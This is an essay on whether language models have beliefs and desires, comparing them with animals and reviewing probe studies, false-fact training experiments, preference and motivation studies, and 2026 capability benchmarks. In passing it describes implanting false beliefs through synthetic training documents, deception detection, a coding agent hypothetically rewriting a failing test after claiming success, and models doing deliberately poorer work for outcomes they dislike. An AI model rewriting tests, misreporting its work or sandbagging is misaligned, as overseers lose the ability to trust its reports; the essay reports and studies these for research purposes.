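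If *Portia*'s detours are evidence that the spider has beliefs, they are also evidence of some intelligence, and explaining them by a simple scanning rule weakens both claims. The spider could still have beliefs without general intelligence, because a belief about one route to one meal doesn't require broad abilities. Experimenters could check this by giving *Portia* a devaluation test like the one for rats, and then a range of problems unrelated to hunting. If the spiders passed the devaluation test but failed the other problems, and poor eyesight or lack of interest could not explain the failures, the results would be good evidence that attitudes don't require general intelligence.

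If no such animal turns up, attitudes may always come with some general intelligence. But that might be no more than a mouse has.

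## Experiments on whether language models act on beliefs and desires

Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion matters only if language models have attitudes. Experimenters can ask a model what it believes and wants, which they can't do with a rat, but the answers are hard to interpret. A model learns mainly by predicting human text, so it may answer as a person would whether or not it has the belief or desire. The more useful experiments examine a model's internal workings, or test how well it performs on tasks where a supposed belief or desire should affect the result.

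### Looking for beliefs inside a model

With people, we can measure confidence by paying for accurate forecasts. Suppose that someone's real confidence that it will rain is p, and she announces a confidence of x. A scheme based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, pays her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

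This is largest when x = p, so she does best by being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that the scheme fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in those numbers.

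A model converts each word of its input into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists over many layers of calculation, then uses the last word's list to predict the next word. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small separate program that receives the activations but not the text. For example, they might use a probe to tell whether the model has just processed a true sentence or a false one. This is a little like using a brain scan to determine whether someone believes a claim.

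A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but the model might not use that information as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on subjects we would expect the model to know. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that correctly classified more than 80% of simple statements of common fact as true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found a feature that correlated with truth in the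 original sentences but not in general.

Coherence means that the state fits together logically. A model that treats "Paris is in France" as true should treat its negation as false, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be sure that it is either even or odd. But many other states would also satisfy this criterion, such as one that tracked what most Westerners believe.

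Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. The evidence is mixed. If we treat activations as the coordinates of a point, true sentences may lie further along some direction than false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this direction could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work in which Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

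The last criterion, use, requires the state to guide what the model does. Suppose a model is offered an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and chooses the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state as a belief. In simpler versions of this test, researchers have changed whether a model classifies a statement as true by altering its activations. A general test is harder to design, because an honest model and a deceitful one would both benefit from true beliefs but would act on them differently.

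The use criterion is close to Heyes and Dickinson's requirement that an animal's representations control behaviour that makes sense in light of their content. None of the four criteria requires much intelligence, and a model with a few simple, mostly true beliefs could meet them all. Uniformity does not require breadth, because it concerns only the subjects that a model already represents. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely because a uniform state is easier to find and interpret.

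### Teaching a model something false

If a model really believes a claim that researchers have taught it, it should use that claim in tasks that never mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, including one that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They then trained a copy of the language model Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

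Some tests related only indirectly to the false claim. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The trained models usually answered as if the false claims were true. A habit of writing "450°F" near "cake" would not explain why a model predicts that ovens will wear out sooner. Like the rats in the devaluation experiments, the models combined something they had recently learned with things they had learned before.

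However, a well-written instruction at the start of the conversation also got a model that had not been trained on the false claims to use them in this way. The two kinds of model differed when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The instructed model often abandoned the claim, while the trained models mostly held to theirs and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

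The trained models were less consistent about claims that contradict basic knowledge. One had learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Neither believing the law nor disbelieving it would predict both responses. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model would be a borderline believer.

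Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce similar beliefs without retraining the model for each one. They trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put new facts in the field and tested whether the model treated them as things it already knew. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, increasing by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in facts over that range. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the model might do less well with others. Its apparent beliefs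 were also easier to change by challenging the model than those of models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger doubted that behaviour alone could distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that has learned to go along with whatever is in the field. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they point toward, to measure the strength of words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words were much stronger when the field contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, false facts produced about the same reading as true ones, which is some evidence that the model wasn't internally rejecting the facts it stated. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the score on some tests but made it harder to trust, because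 the training had rewarded the behaviour that the tests measured.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that models can have beliefs about matters they find plausible, but they are less informative about desires. A model that writes code to set an oven to 450°F for a cake seems to believe something about baking cakes, but it could write the same code without wanting a cake to be baked.

### Internal evidence and behaviour

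In the version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* published in July 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that whether they have stable dispositions to act is still an open question. One of their main examples is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without a description of the board or the rules. Probes of its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had left a quarter of the game's possible positions out of the training data, and the model still played legal moves in them, so it had not simply memorised its answers.

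Stable dispositions are harder to establish because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. Both replies raise problems for interpretationists. If an agent lasts for only one conversation, we have few situations in which to test what it wants. A goal of pleasing the user fits almost anything a model might write, so it has little predictive power unless we can say in advance what would please each user.

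Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier, because researchers have complete access to the inside of a model. Friedman and Duede argue that this access isn't enough, because probes can't separate belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent and stop accepting it when she gets home. Acceptance also guides action, can be fairly coherent and can extend to many subjects, so a state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Beliefs differ from acceptance in that they respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change. We can find out whether a state does this only by observing behaviour in a range of situations.

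They support the point with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had mapped the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that these signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, someone who probes a model without knowing how it behaves may not know what to look for.

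This seems right, but it supports combining the two kinds of evidence. The studies of false facts already combine them to some extent, since they include challenges and indirect tasks as well as internal readings. To test for acceptance, experimenters could also vary what depends on the claim. A model that assumes 450°F in a recipe but checks the temperature before programming a thousand ovens may have accepted the figure without believing it, though a cautious believer might check it too. Friedman and Duede conclude, more radically, that researchers can answer many of the pressing questions about models by studying their behaviour, without first settling whether they have mental states. That may be good advice for engineers, but it doesn't help determine whether Lederman and Mahowald's argument applies to language models.

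### Preferences that don't motivate

People often infer that a model has desires from how it chooses between pairs of outcomes. If a model consistently chooses A over B and B over C, it usually chooses A over C. Researchers can then assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the one with the higher utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models will also work harder for the outcomes they choose.

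The researchers measured the preferences of seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas. Three areas concerned the number of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries or animals of different species. The fourth was government policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, the models tended to value people from sub-Saharan Africa above people from Western Europe.

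Each model then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on what had gone wrong in an incident, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Three other language models compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and the majority decided the winner.

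If the models wanted the outcomes they had chosen, and believed that better writing made those outcomes more likely, the versions written for preferred outcomes should have won more often than they lost. Across 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for those versions.

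| Version expected to win | Version it competed against | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |

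The effort instruction had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It added about 66 words to the incident reports on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. So the models could improve their writing, and the judges could tell when they did. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, explains that the researchers chose writing tasks for this reason. On standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, even a strong plea for effort made no difference, apparently because the models already did as well as they could.

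Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably increase the preferred side's share of wins. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the essay results. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion that the sponsor was fictional.

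The models did respond when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on weapons targeted at particular ethnic groups. They sometimes refused to write anything, and even with those refusals excluded, the harmful versions won only 40.5% of comparisons with versions for which the prompt named no outcome. A similar aversion may explain the one sign of an effect in the main experiment, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to poor work for policies that the models disliked. The models may want to avoid causing harm, or training may have taught them to respond this way to certain descriptions. Either way, they could take account of an outcome mentioned in the prompt.

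Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate behaviour. Their results support this well for the models and tasks they tested, although more than half of the pairs ended in a tie and they did not test the most advanced models available. The experiment is weaker evidence that the models have no desires at all. The prompt told them to "focus solely on the essay topic", so a model that mainly wanted to follow instructions would have had a reason to ignore the pandas. It would also have tried harder when the instructions told it to. The overall results therefore count against a desire to save pandas, but we would expect them both from a model that wants to do as the user asks and from one that follows instructions without wanting anything.

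### When reported motivation predicts behaviour

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were consistent when the researchers repeated the question, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models tended to give coding tasks high ratings and gave low ratings to tedious tasks, such as counting to a billion.

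The ratings also predicted what the models did in separate sessions. When a model had to choose between two tasks and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. The correlation between ratings and another model's assessment of task performance ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked for the ratings. Correlations with assessed effort ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. A correlation of 0.41 means the ratings account for about 17% of the variation in performance, which is modest but comparable to results for people.

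This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because the two designs measure different things. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed what success would bring about, whereas the correlations in Nahum and colleagues come from comparing different tasks, which differ in difficulty as well as appeal. For example, a model can't count to a billion in a single reply, however motivated it is. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that a model's rating may be a prediction of how well it will do. The choices are also less like actions than they seem. The prompt told the model to choose a task and carry it out, but the researchers stopped it as soon as it had chosen, so it never had to do the work.

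In another experiment, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only a sentence placed before it. Promises of money, encouragement and threats of punishment all raised the models' reported motivation, but their effects on performance were mixed. Sentences that described the task as meaningless or futile reliably reduced both effort and quality. In one of these, Nahum and colleagues told the model that its effort would make no real difference and that there was "no point in trying hard". A model might do less because it no longer believed that effort would achieve anything, or because it took the sentence as permission.

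The two studies largely agree that models adjust their effort when the prompt indicates how hard to try, but that promised rewards have little or no consistent effect on the quality of their work. The models' reports of motivation may have come from human writing. These reports correlated 0.47 with people's estimates of how motivated a typical person would be to do the same tasks, and models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

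### A comparison with outcome devaluation

Both studies resemble the experiments in which rats stop working for a food they no longer want, though the comparison is this report's own.

| | Rats and devalued food | Zhou and Ackerman | Nahum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers vary | How much the rat wants the food | How highly the model ranks the outcome | The task, or a sentence placed before it |
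| How the subject learns what its act will bring | By experience | From the prompt | From the prompt, if at all |
| What they measure | How often the rat presses | The quality of the writing | Ratings, choices, effort and quality |
| Main result | The rat presses less for unwanted food | Preferred outcomes make no reliable difference | Ratings predict behaviour, and discouragement reduces effort |

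The incentive experiment more closely matches the experiments on rats. In both, the act stays the same while the value of its outcome differs, and the subject receives no reward during the test that could shape its behaviour. Unlike rats, the models did not respond to the difference in value. Comparing a model's effort on different tasks is more like comparing how hard a rat works at a lever and at a chain. The rat might press the lever more often than it pulls the chain simply because the lever is easier to move.

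But the rats had learned from experience that pressing brought pellets, while the models had only read a sentence about a sponsor. A model might want the pandas to survive but not believe that a better essay would save them. The null result therefore suggests that the models lacked the belief, the desire or both, but we can't tell which.

In a better equivalent, a model would learn by trial that one tool raises money for pandas and another raises money for elephants. It would then learn in passing, from an unrelated document, that the panda fund had already met its target, and would have to choose between the tools without seeing the results. A model that cared about both animals should now favour the elephants. Experimenters would have to word the document carefully, because a model could easily read "pandas no longer need money" as an instruction to use the other tool. Experiments on rats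 avoid this problem because rats change their behaviour after eating their fill, without being told anything.

### Why models can be harder to interpret than animals

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us work out the third. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard to reach a bag on the floor, we can infer that it thinks the food is in the bag. They argue that all three are less certain for a language model than for an animal.

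A model's beliefs can change with the context. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make it admit to being Gemini. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They think the first instruction may really have changed what Gemini believed about itself. This complicates Friedman and Duede's proposal to study behaviour across many contexts. A rat that behaves differently in a new cage probably still believes most of what it believed before, but a new prompt may give a model new beliefs, a part to play, or a reason to lie.

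We also don't know a language model's basic drives. With animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses, and an experimenter can make a rat want food by withholding it. We have no such list for models. To Smith and colleagues, saying that a model wants to reduce its errors in training is like saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness. That goal may describe the process that shaped animals, but few of them ever think about it. Without knowing what a model wants, we can explain the same behaviour in several ways, which is rarely a problem with a rat in a maze. If a model gives a user a wrong answer, it may want to help and be mistaken, or it may know the right answer and want to mislead.

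When a model only produces text, it is hard to tell its actions from its statements. This matters because the best evidence that a person is lying is often that she acts against what she says, for example by assuring us a bridge is safe and then walking several miles to avoid it. If a chatbot calls the bridge safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, we have only the two statements and nothing else to show which one it believes.

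### How far agents help

Smith and colleagues suggest that this last difficulty may be less serious for models that act as agents. An agent can edit files, run programs and use websites, and these actions have effects whether or not anyone reads what it writes. If a coding agent reports that its program works but then rewrites the test that the program failed, the rewrite is evidence that it knew about the problem.

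*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how language model agents break a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code across several files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. This behaviour is at least as flexible as a spider's detour. For an interpretationist, beliefs about the code and an aim of meeting the user's specification explain it far better than any simple rule we could apply.

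Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless see three complications. An agent's goals come from the user, it may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may leave only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The lack of memory seems the least serious. A rabbit that forgot everything overnight could still believe in the afternoon that a fox was near, and developers can give agents a lasting memory. Getting goals from outside is not decisive either, since a rat that experimenters have made hungry still wants food.

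Evidence about what an agent wants is harder to interpret when its goal comes from a user. An agent that fixes a fault at a user's request might want the program to work, might want to obey the user, or might be following instructions without wanting anything. All three explanations predict much the same behavior. To tell them apart, researchers would have to observe what the agent does when following the instruction no longer serves its purpose, for example when the agent discovers that someone else has already fixed the fault or that the user no longer needs the program. Studying agents makes it much easier to distinguish acting from speaking, but researchers still can't be sure what the agents want or whether their beliefs will persist when the prompt changes.

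### Strong abilities, weak evidence of desire

A highly capable system may therefore give us weaker evidence of desire than a rat does. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour would be if the system had the desire than if it didn't:

odds of desire after the evidence = odds before × P(behaviour given desire) / P(behaviour given no desire)

When a rat passes a devaluation test, a few minutes of very simple behaviour provide strong evidence that it acts on beliefs and desires, because a mere habit would be unlikely to produce that result. An agent that spends a day writing an excellent program may provide almost no such evidence, however impressive the program is. The agent is likely to write it if it wants the program to work, but also if training has made it good at completing whatever task a user sets.

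Experiments can give worse evidence about a language model's beliefs and desires when the model is more capable. A rat can't imitate a hungry animal from descriptions because it has never read any, but a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who wanted things. The better it has learned, the more convincingly it can describe desires it may not have, and the better it can work out what an experimenter expects.

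A capable model could still have many desires that current experiments fail to detect. Its beliefs may be easier to find out, because they affect how well it answers questions on related subjects. With a rat, we usually start from what it wants and use its behaviour to work out what it believes, but we may know a good deal about what a language model believes and still be unable to say what, if anything, it wants.

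## What measured ability adds, and where the animal comparison stops

Experiments have not yet settled whether language models have desires, but Lederman and Mahowald base their main argument that models have attitudes on what models can do with names instead. They attribute to models a kind of intention that no spider seems to have, so their argument also tests how far the comparison with animals holds.

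### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model passes on what people have written, as a library or a printing press does, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A copy's meaning is derivative, since it depends on something an agent wrote earlier. For example, a photocopied page of a biography still refers to Shakespeare because an author used the original words to refer to him, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident.

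Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but a bibliotechnist can explain most of these. A simple program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because its words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the way they fit together. A language model does something similar, though much more flexibly, and it would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

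Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 made the name up, it had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also describe, but did not run, an example in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts, and uses the names to describe the picture. No earlier text could refer to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

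With people, the standard explanation comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who introduces a name intends to use it for a particular individual. If GPT-4 intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, there is no puzzle. A bibliotechnist must find the intention in some human being instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intentions might give the name its reference | Why this is doubtful |
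|---|---|
| The people who rated the model's answers during training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The developers | One team might build a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, yet the text would seem equally meaningful |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance |
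| The reader | Readers can also find words in marks left by the wind, or learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" |

They think the reader is the most promising candidate and do not claim to have ruled it out. They also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the new names refer to anything. So they conclude only that the problem provides some evidence that language models have attitudes.

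Another possibility in the Robespierre case is that GPT-4 described Marion Starlight in existing words, and the name may just refer to whoever fits that description. But much of the description also fits Saint-Just and Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and went to the guillotine with him. An intention would settle which of the three the name refers to. We could look for one by asking the model where Marion Starlight grew up and what she did for a living. If it had Robespierre in mind, it should describe a lawyer from Arras, and its later answers should fit him too. If its answers drifted into facts about Saint-Just, we would gain little by supposing that it had intended anyone in particular.

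### No spider names its prey

If the model does have such an intention, someone could object that rabbits, spiders and fish are poor guides to how much intelligence that intention requires. *Portia* may want its prey and believe that a walkway leads to it, but it doesn't invent a name for the prey and use it to inform another spider. The animals show that some attitudes need little intelligence, but it doesn't follow that all attitudes do.

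The objection is right that saying a model has some attitudes or other doesn't imply that it is highly intelligent, since simple animals have attitudes without high intelligence. But people who attribute attitudes to models usually say more than that. Lederman and Mahowald themselves discuss a model that seems to believe that someone called Lu is a professor of French history, and that expects her to hold office hours and read French, whereas no fish has beliefs like these.

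The best reply uses a different example, a three-year-old who names her toy dog Biscuit, asks where Biscuit is, and complains when her brother uses the name for his bear. She intends the name for that toy, and the intention doesn't seem to require unusual sophistication. On the account Lederman and Mahowald take from Kripke, it builds on a more basic ability to refer to things, which people can also exercise by pointing. Like the talkative six-year-old who meets Davidson's conditions for belief, she shows that such an intention doesn't require an ordinary adult's intelligence, but not that a creature could have one without general intelligence.

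Believing a difficult mathematical claim doesn't in itself require great mathematical ability, but believing it for certain reasons does. If a model believes a theorem because it has found a proof that had escaped mathematicians for a century, it must be very good at mathematics. But many people believed the Riemann hypothesis was true because a mathematician told them so, although they could not have stated it. They could have a belief about it because they belonged to a community in which some people understood the words, just as people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him.

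A belief about a difficult subject is a sign of high intelligence only if the believer reached it by difficult reasoning or can do difficult things with it. We have to look at how well a model performs to find out whether it meets either condition.

### Evidence without implication

A second objection is that the successes leading people to attribute attitudes to language models are themselves evidence of intelligence, whether or not the models have attitudes. A rabbit that believes a fox is near shows that beliefs don't guarantee high intelligence, but beliefs could still be evidence of it. The rabbit example gives even less reason to dismiss solving mathematical problems as evidence. Similarly, a doctor considering pneumonia takes a cough into account, even though plenty of people with coughs have only a cold.

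Suppose that high intelligence requires attitudes, and again write H for "highly intelligent" and A for "has attitudes". Everything that has H then also has A, so the probability of having both is just P(H), and

P(H given A) = P(H and A) / P(A) = P(H) / P(A)

Suppose that P(H) is 5% and P(A) is 50%. Then out of 1,000 systems, 50 are highly intelligent and 500 have attitudes, and the 50 are all among the 500. If we learn that a system has attitudes, the probability that it is highly intelligent doubles to 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability, but they show how the size of the effect depends on how common attitudes are:

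| P(A) | P(H given A) when P(H) is 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% |

If even spiders and fish have beliefs, then attitudes are common, and we should have expected a language model to have them too. That puts us near the top of the table, where learning that a model has attitudes is very weak evidence about its intelligence. On Davidson's theory, which limits beliefs to creatures with language, attitudes are rarer, so learning that a model has them is stronger evidence. The animals can therefore weaken the evidence as well as refute the claim that having beliefs implies high intelligence, but only for someone who already accepts a liberal theory of belief.

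The calculation also assumes that nothing could be highly intelligent without attitudes. If something could, the formula becomes

P(H given A) = P(H) × P(A given H) / P(A)

With the same illustrative figures, if only 80% of highly intelligent systems had attitudes, learning that a system had them would raise the probability that it was highly intelligent from 5% to 8%. If only 50% did, the probability would stay at 5%.

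Whatever the right figures are, learning that a system has attitudes adds little evidence of high intelligence once we have measured its abilities directly. If we want to know whether a woman can lift 100 kilograms, it helps to hear that she is a weightlifter, but not after we have watched her lift the bar. Suppose a system has taken a wide range of tests, and the results make it 60% likely to be highly intelligent and 96% likely to have attitudes. Becoming certain that it has attitudes would raise the probability of high intelligence only from 60% to 62.5%. If the system had failed nearly every test, the two probabilities might be 0.1% and 50%, and the same discovery would raise the probability of high intelligence only to 0.2%. High intelligence is a matter of how well a system performs, so attitudes can provide further evidence only about abilities that the tests missed.

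### What the models could do in late 2026

The strongest results are in mathematics, where AI has done things that generations of specialists tried and failed to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results that researchers reported that year. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern fluids. The other is a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The original Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. OpenAI also announced two results on the gaps between primes when it released GPT-6 Astra.

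Other results are less even. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 on mathematics. But it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and that AI could not yet do Epoch's jobs. The two leading models in October scored 65% on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. They think ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to such work,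 partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. That is a real limitation, but most people could not meet the standard either.

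*Humanity's First Exam* instead tests models on problems that people find easy. One prompt pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts and at least three of four people had got it right. They then wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but not the difficulty. The final test has 136 families of four prompts each, and 18 models attempted every prompt six times.

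The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would succeed on all 16 attempts at a family of four prompts, with four attempts per prompt. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have succeeded on all 16 in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore be concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong.

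People working with only pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final test correctly, and typically took about a minute on each. On a single attempt, the best models did better than individual people, even though the test was built from the mistakes of earlier models and from questions that most people had answered correctly. Nobody tested whether one person could get all 16 attempts right, so we can't say that the models are less reliable than people.

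People and the models differ most in which problems are hard for them. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on logic and mathematics and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something is, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. In two-fifths of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

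The best models can solve new problems in mathematics, programming, writing and everyday reasoning, so it is hard to deny that they have general intelligence. Whether they are at the human level depends on which humans they are compared with. They probably do better than the median adult on most text-only tasks, but they do not yet match Epoch's staff. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sets the bar at "most human experts at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" reaches it, with weaknesses that are now harder to describe than simple errors. None of these models is a superintelligence under the definition Genewein and colleagues proposed, which requires a system to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

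The animal argument shows that we cannot infer high intelligence from attitudes alone. This would be true even if a superintelligence arrived next month, so the argument gives no reason to think that superintelligence is distant. It also concerns creatures whose abilities barely change from one century to the next. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Forecasts of superintelligence should be based on trends like this one, not on the comparison with animals.

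### High ability without attitudes

Perhaps, conversely, anything highly intelligent must have beliefs and desires. The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation of up to an hour and store the list in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person answers, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that it had no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

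Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would count a big enough lookup table as highly intelligent. If we use "intelligent" in their sense and agree with Block that the machine has no mind, then high ability does not imply attitudes.

Interpretationists may find it hard to agree with Block. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA had beliefs because treating it as a table of replies predicts its blunders better. Block's machine makes no blunders, and nobody could search its table by hand to predict its next reply. Attributing beliefs and desires to the machine is by far the easiest way to predict what it will print, so it seems to have them by Lederman and Mahowald's tests. An interpretationist can accept that conclusion or add a further condition for having beliefs.

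Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a system has attitudes only if we can explain its behaviour without referring to someone else's thoughts about that very behaviour. They propose this condition for puppets, fictional characters and companies, but it would help here too. A marionette can behave in very complex ways, but it fails the condition because every movement depends on what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. Block's machine also fails, because a programmer chose each of its lines as a sensible thing to say. Language models pass, since their developers do not choose the replies. The condition would not exclude a lookup table that formed by cosmic accident, but few theories can handle such cases.

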